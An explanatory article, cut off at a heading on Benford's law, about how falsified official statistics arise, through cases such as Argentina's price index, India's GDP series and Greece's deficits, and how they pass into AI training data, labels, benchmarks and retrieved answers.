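# Detecting falsified government statistics in AI training and evaluation data

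## Why official figures get falsified and how they reach AI models

Most of what people know about the size of an economy, inflation or unemployment comes from official statistics, the figures that government bodies compile and publish. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The budget deficit is another. Governments also hold administrative data, which are counts that agencies produce while doing their work. For example, a health ministry counts the vaccinations its clinics give, a registry counts deaths, and an environment bureau logs pollution readings.

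AI developers use both kinds of figures in bulk, usually without asking how governments produced them. This is mostly harmless, but some governments have published figures they knew to be false, typically because someone stood to gain or lose by the number. Those errors carry over into models trained on the figures and into the scores of models tested against them.

International rules exist to prevent falsification. In 1994 the UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, the first principle is that an impartial agency should compile the figures. But that agency belongs to the state whose performance it measures. Governments want to report high growth and small deficits, and Aragão and Linsi (2022) point out in *Many shades of wrong* that only governments' own administrations have the raw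 data to compute the numbers.

### How a GDP figure travels

Statisticians assemble GDP from records that other people made for other reasons. According to *Understanding the New Series of GDP* (2026), from India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (MoSPI), the ministry gets the output of companies from their filings with the corporate registry, the output of banks and insurers from the central bank and the financial regulators, and the output of government from central and state budgets and the accounts of local bodies. Households and very small businesses file nothing, so the ministry relies on surveys for them. From each source it works out the value added, which is the value of what a producer makes minus the cost of the inputs. It sums these, adds taxes on products and subtracts subsidies.

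To get the growth rate reported in the news, statisticians remove price changes from this sum. If a country makes 100 bicycles at 1,000 rupees each, and the next year makes 100 bicycles at 1,100 rupees, the value of its output has risen by 10 per cent but its real output has not changed. Statisticians correct for this by dividing by a price index, the deflator, and the choice of deflator can move the growth rate by whole percentage points. Quarterly figures involve still more estimation. MoSPI's *Press Note on New Series of GDP Estimates with Base Year 2022-23* (2026) explains that the office carries the previous year's estimate forward using indicators that are available sooner.

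National statistical offices pass their figures to international bodies such as the World Bank, which takes national accounts from official sources and from reports that its country units gather. According to the credits of the World Bank's *World Development Indicators 2014* (2014), regional staff collected the data for low- and middle-income economies through an annual Unified Survey. The bank does not measure the economy again itself, and it acknowledges that the quality of global data depends on how well the national systems perform. Even so, a figure gains authority when the bank republishes it. The economist Joshua Greenstein, writing on the blog Developing Economics, describes governments "laundering" doubtful statistics by submitting them to an international body, which republishes them, and then citing that body as proof of their success.

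A false entry can get in at any point along this route. If a district official inflates a count, an honest national office will add it to the national total, and the compilers of an international database will publish that total in good faith. The resulting table lists a figure for each country and year but doesn't show who reported the underlying numbers or to whom.

### Falsification and its neighbours

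A figure is falsified if its producer publishes it knowing that it differs from what the stated method would give, or after arranging for it to differ. This includes cases where a minister replaces staff or excludes inconvenient price quotes, then deliberately avoids asking how the figure was affected.

That is narrower than the everyday meaning of "manipulation". Aragão and Linsi, who interviewed insiders and read the documents from three scandals, describe four ways a government can manipulate a figure. It can make the statistics office publish a figure that its statisticians know to be wrong. It can press them for a convenient guess when nobody knows the right figure. It can steer them towards whichever permitted method gives the most flattering result. Or it can leave them alone and rearrange its own finances so that a correct calculation gives a good result. The first is falsification,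 and so is the second if the guess replaces what the method would have produced. The last two are not, however cynical they may be.

The distinction matters because the permitted range can be very wide. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation in which foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies are worth between 22 and 156 per cent of Danish GDP, depending on which internationally accepted method is used. In their three cases, they found that direct orders to publish a wrong number were rare and subtler methods were more common. But they chose cases in which the government was caught, so they can't estimate how often either happens.

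Several other things look like falsification from a distance.

**Weak capacity.** In November 2010 Ghana's statistics office moved the base year for its GDP calculation from 1993 to 2006, which raised the country's GDP figure by about 60 per cent. In April 2014 Nigeria moved its base year from 1990 to 2010, which raised its 2013 GDP figure by 89 per cent and made it the largest economy in Africa. The old Nigerian figure had missed nearly half of the economy, including mobile phones and the film industry, because the office was still using weights from a time when these industries barely existed, not because anyone had hidden them. Aragão and Linsi draw on fieldwork in West African statistics offices by the historian Morten Jerven, who found that governments there often did not know their own national income. Large revisions also happen outside Africa, as an economist pointed out in Business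 Today's *Vietnam revised GDP by 25% in 2019* (2026). An honest error of this size can do more harm to people using the data than most deliberate falsification.

India's GDP figures are a current example of a dispute over method. In January 2015 India adopted a GDP series (a series is one statistic for one place, followed over time) with 2011-12 as its base year. In March 2026 the economists Anand, Felman and Arvind Subramanian argued in a paper that this series had overstated growth by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year, which over thirteen years compounds to roughly a fifth of GDP. Much of their case concerned the deflator, the price measure used to remove inflation from GDP. India used wholesale prices, which swing with oil and other commodities, and when those fell the statistics office removed too little inflation and counted the rest as growth. *What the Data Cannot Say* (Singh and Sinha,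 2026), a note for the prime minister's economic council, attacks the paper's statistics but allows that its argument about deflators may have merit. According to ISPP, the International Monetary Fund graded India's national accounts C, its second-lowest mark, in October 2025, citing the deflators and the outdated base year among other problems.

MoSPI replaced the series in February 2026. The new one has 2022-23 as its base year, removes price changes separately from inputs and outputs in manufacturing and agriculture, and draws on yearly surveys of small businesses. BasisPoint Insight's *Base Year Revision Lifts India’s 2025-26 GDP Growth to 7.6%* (2026) reported growth of 7.6 per cent for 2025-26, against 7.4 in the old series. The argument resumed at the end of August, when the ministry announced growth of 7.8 per cent for April to June. Critics noticed that the figure for the same quarter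 of the previous year, in current prices, had fallen from 86 trillion rupees to 80 trillion. Without that reduction, they said, growth in current prices would have been 2.6 per cent. IANS's *Based on new series* (2026) reported that the ministry rejected the charge, saying the critics had compared a figure from the old series with one from the new.

The ministry is right on that point, but other objections are harder to dismiss. Rajeswari Sengupta, an economist in Mumbai, asked in Business Standard's *The GDP debate, redux* (2026) how the economy could grow by 8 per cent, and its import-dependent industrial sector by 10, in a quarter when the volume of imports fell by 1 per cent. The India Forum's *How Credible are India's New Manufacturing GDP Estimates?* (2026) put the overstatement of manufacturing at between 24.5 and 40.9 per cent. A deputy governor of the central bank countered in November,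 in IANS's *New GDP series narrows demand-supply estimate gap, improves policy assessment* (2026), that estimates from the production side and the spending side now agree much more closely. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the new procedure adjusts the two sides until they match. The gap in current prices for 2022-23 and 2023-24 is exactly zero in the ministry's tables.

None of these critics has shown that the ministry computed one number and printed another, so this is a dispute over method. However, the test for falsification compares a figure with the producer's stated method. The ministry published its consolidated account of sources and methods only on 21 September 2026, as IANS's *MOSPI releases publication on data, methodologies for compiling new GDP series* (2026) reported, almost seven months after the series itself. Until then, outsiders had committee reports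 and press releases but could not be certain what the stated method was.

Governments can also withhold figures. In *The Invisible Asset* (2026), India's former finance secretary Arvind Mayaram describes research that found the government withheld the first results of its labour force survey for nearly two years, until after an election. Russia has withdrawn whole datasets since 2022. A missing figure can easily become a false one if whoever builds a dataset fills the gap by drawing a line between the neighbouring years. The gaps also aren't random, as Aragão and Linsi cite research that found more missing data in autocracies than in democracies.

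**Political pressure without demonstrated falsification.** On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and lowered its counts for May and June. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records that he called the numbers "rigged". He offered no evidence. Some Republicans opposed his first choice to replace her, E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Trump withdrew the nomination. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026.

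A year of strain at the agency had by then produced no sign of falsified figures. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that the bureau kept reporting job losses in some months, and that on the day of the vote it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau did lose capacity. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, it had cut the sample of prices used for the inflation index, and a 43-day government shutdown left the United States without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the agency's history. Careful users of American data should therefore expect more noise and some gaps, while falsification remains a risk that nobody has shown to have happened.

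### Reporting incentives

The firing did change what a commissioner can expect to happen after reporting an unfavorable number. A reporting incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on the reported number and falls on someone able to influence it. Both conditions are necessary. A farmer with rainfall insurance has a stake in the rain gauge reading, but that is harmless unless the insurer asks the farmer to read the gauge.

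In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. Administrative data are especially vulnerable. A clinic, for example, counts its own vaccinations, and its budget or its manager's career may depend on the count.

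Aragão and Linsi's survey of the research finds that pressure to falsify national statistics rises when an outside body sets a hard target, an election is near, or the government is short of money. The European Union's limits on deficits and debt for countries wishing to share the euro are the standard example of a target. A government can also have a more direct financial motive, as in Argentina, where the state owed interest on bonds tied to its own inflation index. Governments can also have reason to make their figures look worse. Poor countries qualify for some kinds of aid only while their income per head stays below a World Bank threshold, and Aragão and Linsi cite a study whose results suggest that governments manage their reported income with the threshold in mind.

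The incentive to falsify also predicts whether a false figure will be too high or too low. A surprising number therefore deserves less suspicion if it goes against the interest of whoever reported it than if it serves that interest.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose five provinces each grew by 5 per cent, and their clerks are honest but careless. They report 4.1, 5.6, 4.8, 5.7 and 4.8 per cent. Each figure is wrong, but the average is correct at 5.0. This is random error, and more data reduces its effect on the average.

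Now suppose that each governor's promotion depends on growth and each adds two points. The reports are 6.1, 7.6, 6.8, 7.7 and 6.8, and they average 7.0. Five hundred provinces would give the same answer. Error of this sort, which leans in one direction for a whole group of figures so that averaging does not remove it, is systematic error. In symbols, if province $i$ reports

$$r_i = t_i + b + e_i,$$

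where $t_i$ is the truth, $b$ the shared lean and $e_i$ an independent random slip with a typical size of $\sigma$, then the average of $n$ reports misses the true average by $b$ plus a random part of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma$ at one point and a hundred provinces, the random part falls to a tenth of a point, and $b$ stays at two.

Falsification is especially awkward for machine learning when only some provinces do it, because the errors then follow a pattern that a model can learn. If the inflated figures come mainly from coastal provinces, for example, or from those with ambitious governors, a model trained on them will learn that such provinces grow faster.

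### Four routes into AI systems

Official figures first reach a language model through pretraining text, the enormous body of web pages, books and articles from which the model learns to predict the next word. News agencies rewrite a ministry's press note and websites copy the agencies, so a single official number can appear thousands of times while a critic's estimate appears in a few places. Old versions also stay on the web. Mondal (2026) reported in *GDP revisions result of new, improved indicators, not correction of errors* that India's growth figure for 2023-24 was 7.2 per cent in February 2026 and has been 7.3 per cent since the August update. Both official numbers are in the pretraining text.

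Official figures reach models that predict quantities through labels, the values a model learns to predict for its training examples. Someone training a model to estimate incomes from satellite photographs needs photographs of places with known incomes, and a district's official GDP is the obvious label for photographs of that district. If officials have inflated the figure, training will penalize the model for predicting the true value.

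A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and its answer key lists the values it treats as correct. If the key for a question about India's growth in 2023-24 dates from February, a model that answers 7.3% is marked wrong. That error comes from an ordinary revision, and someone can quickly correct the key. With a falsified figure, there may be no later official number to prompt a correction, and the scores will favour the model that repeats the government's version most closely.

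Finally, many assistants look figures up when a user asks, using a search engine or a database such as the World Bank's. This protects the user against outdated and invented numbers but not falsified ones, since the assistant will accurately quote the false figure and cite a respectable source. Whoever runs the assistant can address this fairly easily by attaching a warning to the source, which doesn't require retraining the model.

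### Checking a figure against something its producer does not control

The most useful way for people outside the government to detect a falsified figure is to compare it with a record that the falsifiers could not have altered. The economist Bruno Frey recommends this in *Governments Manipulate Data* (2021) and gives as examples information from black markets and the light that satellites record at night. Such a record is a proxy, a separately recorded quantity that moves with the one of interest.

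Checking an official figure against a proxy requires knowing how closely the two move together. The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose that in countries with trustworthy accounts, electricity use rises by 0.8 per cent for every 1 per cent of GDP growth. If a government reports growth of 10 per cent, the country's electricity use should rise by about 8 per cent. If the grid operator's meters show a rise of 2 per cent, either the growth figure is wrong or something else has changed, such as a shift from steel mills to software. In a rapidly changing economy, the test will therefore flag many figures that nobody falsified.

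The Indian dispute shows how hard the comparison can be. Anand, Felman and Subramanian compared growth in output with five indicators, including exports, bank credit and electricity use, before and after the change of method. The correlation with exports (on a scale from −1 to +1) fell from +0.40 to −0.15, and they took the breakdown of the correlations across the indicators as a sign that measured GDP no longer tracked the economy. Singh and Sinha replied that there were only 17 yearly observations before the change and 11 after it. Dropping a single year changes the −0.15 to +0.22, and restoring the two pandemic years that the paper left out changes it to +0.49. They calculated that a correlation would have to change by about 0.87 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and none of the five changed that much.

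The reply comes from the prime minister's advisers, but its arithmetic about small samples is sound. Singh and Sinha estimate that the test had, on average, a 15 per cent chance of detecting a real change, so a result that is not statistically significant is also weak evidence that the official series is accurate. Some of the indicators, such as tax receipts and the index of industrial production, also come from the Indian state, so comparing the official series with them would not reveal falsification if the government had adjusted both.

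## Argentina's consumer price index and online shop prices

Argentina's consumer price index (CPI) measures how fast the prices households pay are rising. It allowed a better test than India's GDP, whose critics had only short yearly series, some of them compiled by the Indian state. Cavallo's *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) used supermarket prices that software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) copied from the web every day for three and a half years. Those prices rose an average of 20 per cent a year, while the official figure for the same kinds of goods was 8 per cent.

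### How the government took over the index

Argentine inflation had climbed since 2003 and passed 12 per cent a year in 2006, despite subsidies and price controls. According to Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, the government then tried to find out which shops the national statistics institute, INDEC, visited to collect prices. Statistics offices keep such lists secret because a government could use them to pressure those shops. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and removed the staff who computed the CPI. The prosecution's outline for a later trial, Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Indice del alegato fiscal Causa 5197 Manipulacion de datos del Indec* (2024), lists the harassment and resignations of two of them, Clyde Trabucchi and Graciela Bevacqua.

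The defendant in that trial was Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade. MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024) reported his conviction for rigging INDEC's data in 2006 and 2007. La Voz reported that an appeals court upheld his suspended sentence and six-year ban from public office. According to Cholila Online (2025), he was convicted of abuse of authority and destruction of public records, and only the Supreme Court could still overturn the verdict.

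A conviction for those offences does not establish what inflation really was, and Moreno maintains that the judiciary has vindicated the figures. Federal appeal judges in a different court did twice uphold INDEC's inflation figures against a holder of inflation-linked bonds, El Cronista reported. The case that the numbers were false rests on evidence from outside the courts.

A low index saved the state money on its inflation-linked bonds, whose payouts followed the index through a coefficient called the CER, as El Cronista explains. The federal government could also avoid sharing surplus tax revenue with the provinces by budgeting for low inflation. Cavallo thinks both sums were negligible next to the damage. He considers it more likely that officials wanted to hide a rise in inflation they believed was temporary, then found it harder every year to admit it. Employers also stood to gain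 if unions accepted the official index in wage bargaining. But the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in 2011 and again in 2012, far more than its own inflation figure justified.

Private forecasters kept publishing higher estimates, and the government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative. In February 2011 several forecasters received letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail. Notife's *Procesan a Moreno por sus abusos en defensa de la inflación oficial* reports that twelve firms were fined. El Cronista reported that appeal judges later annulled fines on several firms, including Bevacqua's consultancy and that of Jorge Todesca, who went on to run INDEC. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, announced that they would stop publishing their own price estimates.

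### From web pages to a price index

The complaint about small samples was fair, but Cavallo could answer it. His data, from the Billion Prices Project at MIT, covered two supermarket chains in Argentina and one each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The software tracked an average of more than 20,000 products per chain. It collected prices remotely, so Argentine officials could not interfere.

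In the code of a shop's web page, the tags stay the same while the content between them changes. Once someone shows the software which tags enclose a product's name and price, it can record every product on the site each day. Supermarkets also group similar products, such as all the milk, under one web address. Cavallo assigned those addresses to the official CPI categories, which sorted thousands of items at once. In Argentina, the milk category alone had 781 varieties.

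The index compares each product only with itself on the previous day. If $p_{i,t}$ is the price of product $i$ on day $t$, and category $j$ has $n_j$ products that day, the category's daily change is the geometric mean

$$R^j_t = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n_j}.$$

Multiplying the daily changes together gives the category's index since the start, $I^j_t = R^j_1 \times R^j_2 \times \dots \times R^j_t$. This is the chaining step. A weighted average across categories then gives the supermarket index,

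$$S_t = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W} I^j_t,$$

where $w_j$ is the category's weight in the official CPI and $W$ is the sum of the weights used.

Suppose a shop sells two cartons of milk, and the price of one rises from 100 to 105 pesos while the other stays the same. The change for milk is $\sqrt{1.05 \times 1.00}$, or 1.025. If all milk rises by another 1 per cent the next day, the milk index reaches 1.035. Milk had a weight of 1.27 per cent in Argentina's CPI and bread 2.50, so if the bread index is 1.02 by then, an index of just these two would be 1.025, a rise of 2.5 per cent.

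A product that disappears from the shop simply drops out, and a new one counts from its second day. When a price is missing for a few days, the software carries the last one forward. Because the weights are INDEC's own, nobody can attribute a gap to Cavallo's having counted bread more heavily than the government did. (For Venezuela, and for the second Argentine chain, the data had no categories, so he took a plain geometric average of all price changes.)

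He then compared the result with the official indexes for food, drink and household goods rather than the whole CPI. The goods he covered made up 48.5 per cent of the Argentine CPI by weight, so his study does not test the official figures for rents, bus fares or school fees.

### Why Chile and Colombia matter to the case against Argentina

| Country | Official inflation, % a year | Online inflation, % a year | Online minus official, points | Correlation of the annual rates |
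|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 8.38 | 20.14 | +11.8 | 0.84 |
| Brazil | 5.91 | 4.72 | −1.2 | 0.09 |
| Chile | 3.19 | 3.00 | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| Colombia | 3.73 | 4.88 | +1.2 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 29.38 | 27.43 | −2.0 | −0.08 |

Online inflation in Argentina was mostly two to three times the official rate. These figures are averages for supermarket goods over the period of Cavallo's study.

Argentina's 12-point gap is hard to attribute to the online method, because the same method came within two points of the official figure in the other four countries, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Any tendency for websites to raise prices faster than physical shops, for big chains to raise them faster than street markets, or for the method itself to overstate inflation would apply in those countries too. High inflation doesn't explain the gap either, since Venezuela's was higher.

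The comparison does assume that the other four governments published honest figures. Agreement between two independent sources is decent evidence of that, because a falsified figure would match the shop prices only by luck. Four countries with one supermarket each are still a small sample, and they can't rule out something peculiar to Argentina. Cavallo looked for it in several places:

- **The shop.** A second Argentine chain, which sold only online and to richer customers, also showed inflation well above the official rate.
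- **Price controls.** INDEC might have been recording controlled prices. The websites marked such goods, and 597 products carried the mark at some point. Controls lasted a few weeks, prices jumped when they ended, and average inflation for these goods came out much the same as for everything else.
- **The basket.** INDEC published the exact contents of the food basket it used to measure extreme poverty. Cavallo priced 45 matching items. By March 2011 his basket had risen by 91 per cent and INDEC's by 31. His also jumped in March 2008, when striking farmers blocked the roads and food ran short, while INDEC's hardly moved.
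- **Cherry-picking.** He built an index from whichever product in each group had risen least over the whole period, a choice that nobody could have made without hindsight. Its annual rate was still often twice the official one.

Monthly official and online inflation rates correlated more closely in Argentina than in any of the other countries, as the last column of the table shows. A check that relied on correlation, as much of the argument over India's GDP did, would have passed Argentina and flagged Brazil and Venezuela, even though Argentina's official inflation was far too low. Cavallo closely reproduced the official series by keeping only a third of each day's inflation in his online series. He infers that someone scaled down the final total, which only a handful of staff see, and left the thousands of individual prices alone. This explanation fits the data well, but he had no direct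 evidence of how the alteration happened.

### What a false price index does to other statistics

Small yearly errors in a price index compound. If true inflation is 20 per cent a year and reported inflation is 8 per cent, which is close to the Argentine averages, then after four years prices have reached $1.20^4 = 2.07$ times their starting level, while the official index stands at $1.08^4 = 1.36$. Several other statistics that depend on the index also become wrong, even if nobody falsifies them directly.

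Someone whose wage rose from 1,000 to 2,074 pesos can buy the same amount as before. But dividing the new wage by the official index gives a real value of 1,524 pesos, an apparent rise of 52 per cent.

A poverty line that starts at 1,000 pesos should rise to 2,074, but the official line rises only to 1,360. A household with 1,700 pesos therefore cannot afford the basket but is not counted as poor. Cavallo estimated that 25.9 per cent of people in Argentina were poor in early 2011, against 9.9 per cent in the official figures, and that 6.69 per cent were extremely poor, against 2.5 per cent.

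If output in current prices grows by 22 per cent a year and prices rise by 20 per cent, real growth is $1.22/1.20 - 1$, or 1.7 per cent. A statistician who used a false index showing 8 per cent inflation as the GDP deflator would report 13 per cent. INDEC's GDP deflator tracked the CPI from 1994 to 2006, but rose much faster from 2007. Cavallo suspects that the government allowed this because using the CPI would have produced years of growth above 10 per cent, which nobody would have believed. A dataset builder can look for this sort of disagreement between two official series without outside data. When Cavallo replaced the deflator with his online index, estimated growth in the year to March 2011 fell from about 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That estimate is rough, since supermarket prices are a poor guide to the cost of machinery or exports.

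The understated index reduces payments to bondholders, as it does the poverty line. On a loan of 1,000 pesos linked to the index, the state repays 1,360 pesos instead of 2,074, about a third less than it owed.

The index level also stays wrong after the falsification ends. If honest statisticians take over in the fifth year, the yearly inflation rates are correct from then on, but the index stays 34 per cent too low until someone revises the earlier figures. That error carries over into any comparison of wages or output across the break, and into any model trained on such comparisons. Researchers can avoid it by using a substitute index. IADE, an Argentine economic research institute, published wage tables that used prices from nine provinces instead of INDEC's.

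### The replacement indexes and the basket dispute of 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data, and in July 2011 it found Argentina in breach over both the CPI and GDP. On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure because the country had made insufficient progress (IMF, 2013). The Bangkok Post reported that the economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, called the censure a "double standard" and promised a new method by the end of that year. The IMF then set its own deadline of the end of March 2014 for a new national CPI and revised GDP, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*.

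Mauricio Macri's government, which took office in December 2015, declared a statistical emergency and stopped publishing the index. La Nación's *El Indec estimó que no habrá IPC por ocho meses* reported that INDEC told people to use the indexes of Buenos Aires city and San Luis province in the meantime. Bevacqua, who had returned as technical director, wanted until late 2016 to build a reliable index, but the new leadership wanted one in 60 days and dismissed her, according to Universidad del Salvador's *Informe Económico Mensual* (2016), which described the dismissal as a continuation of the earlier political pressure. The resulting index satisfied the IMF, which announced the end of its censure that November (IMF, 2016). Anyone who downloads Argentine inflation data therefore gets a falsified period followed by a gap.

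A new argument began on 2 February 2026, when INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned eight days before the agency was due to publish a revised CPI. The revision would have based its weights on a 2017–18 household spending survey instead of one from 2004–05. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed it until disinflation was "consolidated" and said it made virtually no difference (MercoPress, 2026). The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called this interference and noted that the method had been ready for over a year. Llaneza, a critic at INDEC, told the Buenos Aires Herald that it felt like 2007 again. Caputo replied that there was nothing to hide (Buenos Aires Times, *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure*, 2026).

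The old weights matter because households now spend a larger share on electricity and gas, whose prices have risen fast. In Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%* (2026), the consultancy Equilibra estimates inflation in the year to October at about 35 per cent with the postponed weights, against 33.1 officially. Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, gives 36.2 per cent for a basket updated to 2026, against 33.4. In El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*, the consultancy Qualy calculates that cumulative inflation since December 2023 would have been 15.5 points higher with the updated index. Because prices more than quadrupled in that period, the gap in the price level is under 4 per cent. In the period Cavallo studied, the gap grew by about 11 per cent a year.

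Caputo understated the difference, but this is not a repeat of 2007. INDEC is publishing what its stated method gives, and the government has chosen to keep an outdated method that suits it. An economist quoted by Perfil adds that in some months the new weights would give a lower figure than the old. A recalculation that changes only the weights could not expose false prices. Buenos Aires city's separate index is a better check for that, and *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja* (Jueguen, 2026) reported that the national figure for July was well below the city's. One city's prices can easily rise faster than a country's for a month, so the gap would mean little unless it persisted.

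### Turkey, where the outside index lacks a benchmark

Turkey has had rival inflation figures for years. For November 2026 the state statistics institute, TÜİK, reported annual inflation of 30.08 per cent, and ENAG, an independent group of researchers, reported 44.57 per cent, according to Kısa Dalga's *TÜİK ve ENAG, kasım ayı enflasyonunu açıkladı* (2026). These rates imply an 11 per cent gap in price levels after a single year, the same size as Argentina's. The official annual rate rose slightly from October, while ENAG's fell from 45.12 per cent.

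ENAG's figure is weaker evidence of falsified inflation statistics in Turkey than Cavallo's was in Argentina. Cavallo could show that his method gave the right answer in Chile and Colombia, but ENAG measures only Turkey, so nobody knows how far its index would differ from an honest official one.

Coverage is another difficulty. Cavallo compared supermarket goods with supermarket goods, whereas the Turkish headline figures cover everything households buy, including services that are hard to price from the web. Rents could open a large gap between online and official figures even if nobody falsified either. Advertisements show what landlords ask for empty flats, while a consumer index should reflect what all tenants pay, and most tenants are partway through a contract. When rents are rising fast, asking rents run well ahead of what tenants pay on average.

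TÜİK filed a criminal complaint against ENAG in 2021, accusing it of misleading the public, and critics object that ENAG discloses too little for anyone to reproduce its index. ENAG's defenders reply that TÜİK stopped publishing average prices for individual products in 2022, which removed the easiest way to check the official index. The defenders have the stronger complaint because a state institute has a greater duty to publish, but TÜİK's failure to do so doesn't make ENAG's figures correct.

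A third index is closer to TÜİK's than to ENAG's. Samanyolu Haber's *ENAG kasım ayı enflasyon verilerini açıkladı* (2026) gives the Istanbul Chamber of Commerce's figure for retail prices in the city as 32.32 per cent, about two points above TÜİK's official national rate and twelve below ENAG's. The index covers only one city, and Turkish chambers of commerce are not wholly independent of the state, so it can't settle which of the two rates is right.

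A simple test could help settle the dispute by comparing ENAG's prices for food and household goods with TÜİK's for the same categories, and by running ENAG's method in a country whose index nobody doubts. Until then, Turkish inflation, like Russian inflation, is a disputed series, and a dataset should include both figures with a note that they are disputed. A forecasting model trained on one and scored on the other would be off by about 14 points even if it had learned its training series perfectly.

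## Greek deficit figures and Benford's law

Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation figures because shops publish their prices. Nobody can do the same for a budget deficit, the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year, because only the government holds the accounts. Greece understated its deficits for years. In 2011 four German economists tested its figures without any outside record by comparing the first digits of the reported numbers with Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many natural collections of numbers.

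### How the 2009 deficit went from 3.7 to 15.4 per cent

The European Union limits a member's deficit to 3 per cent of GDP and its public debt to 60 per cent. Countries that wanted the euro had to meet the deficit limit and at least be moving towards the debt limit. The Stability and Growth Pact keeps both limits in force after a country adopts the euro, and countries with deficits above 3 per cent face closer supervision and possible fines. Greek governments therefore had a strong incentive to report low figures.

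Greece adopted the euro in 2001. Three years later a new government revised the deficit for 1999, a year that had counted towards Greece's entry, from below the limit of 3 per cent of GDP to above it. Because the limit is a ratio, a government can also meet it by reporting a higher GDP. Harford (2011) recalls in *Look out for No. 1* that Greece's GDP rose by 25 per cent overnight in 2006, when Greece tried to count prostitution and money laundering among other industries. An increase of that size would reduce a deficit of 3.7 per cent to 2.96 per cent. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, eventually accepted an increase of less than 10 per cent.

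The figure for 2009 moved much further:

| Date | Deficit for 2009, % of GDP | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2009 | 3.7 | The outgoing government's forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | The new government's forecast |
| January 2010 | about 12.75 | Greece's updated estimate |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | The first figure for the completed year |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | The corrected figure from the new statistics authority |

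The October change comes from EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010), the January estimate from the EU decision on Greece's deficit on EUR-Lex, and the April figure from MNI (2010). The 15.4% figure comes from bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). Later revisions have changed it by less than a percentage point.

Falsification does not account for the whole climb. The 3.7 per cent figure was a forecast for a year still in progress, and tax revenue was collapsing in a recession. An EU official told MNI that the April revision was no surprise, since both sides had understood the earlier number to be a forecast. The 2008 figure is harder to excuse because that year was over. In October 2009 Greece raised it from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent. According to the European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010), the previous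 year's state budget balance is quite stable by October in most member states.

EU finance ministers asked the Commission to investigate. Its January 2010 report, as quoted by EUobserver, described "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009". Eurostat had already placed a general reservation on the Greek data, meaning that it published the numbers but would not vouch for them. Disputes continued through 2010 over the accounts of the social security funds, which public bodies counted as part of the government, and currency swaps with Goldman Sachs. In such a swap, a bank pays a government money up front and recovers it through higher payments later, which amounts to a loan that need not appear as debt. Disputes over classification may involve no false entry, so the claim that the Greek deficit was falsified is true of some of the missing points and unproven for others.

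### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In August 2010 Greece appointed Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist at the IMF, to run its newly independent statistics authority, ELSTAT. Eurostat sent a mission to review the methods, and Greece submitted new figures on 10 November, according to the European Parliament. Georgiou had not put them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Xafa (2025) points out in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that the European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for the figures.

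Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Andreas Georgiou, the head of the national statistics agency, in September 2011. According to The Economist's *Significant figure*, one accusation was that he had inflated the deficit and so forced Greece to seek a bail-out, costing it €171 billion. He could not have caused the bail-out, because Greece agreed to it in May 2010, three months before he took office. A weaker accusation is that his higher figure led the lenders to demand deeper cuts. That is possible in principle, but it would discredit him only if the figure was wrong. Xafa, a former IMF official who supports him, notes that the European institutions and successive Greek governments validated it. In 2019 judges cleared him of inflating the deficit for the third time.

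The other main accusation concerned the missing board vote. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) records that three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, that a second trial convicted him in 2017, and that the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018. He received a two-year suspended sentence. Greek courts also held him liable for "simple slander", which Amstat News (2023) explains as making true statements that damage someone's reputation. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial on the board vote. The Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling that May. It then reopened the board-vote case and annulled that conviction too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (September 2026).

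For eight years, the final ruling of the Greek courts was against the man who had corrected the figures. Even the conviction that stood concerned a vote, and the court did not have to decide whether the deficit figure of 15.4 percent of GDP was right. Court verdicts are therefore an unreliable way to choose falsified series for testing a detection method.

### Why first digits follow a pattern

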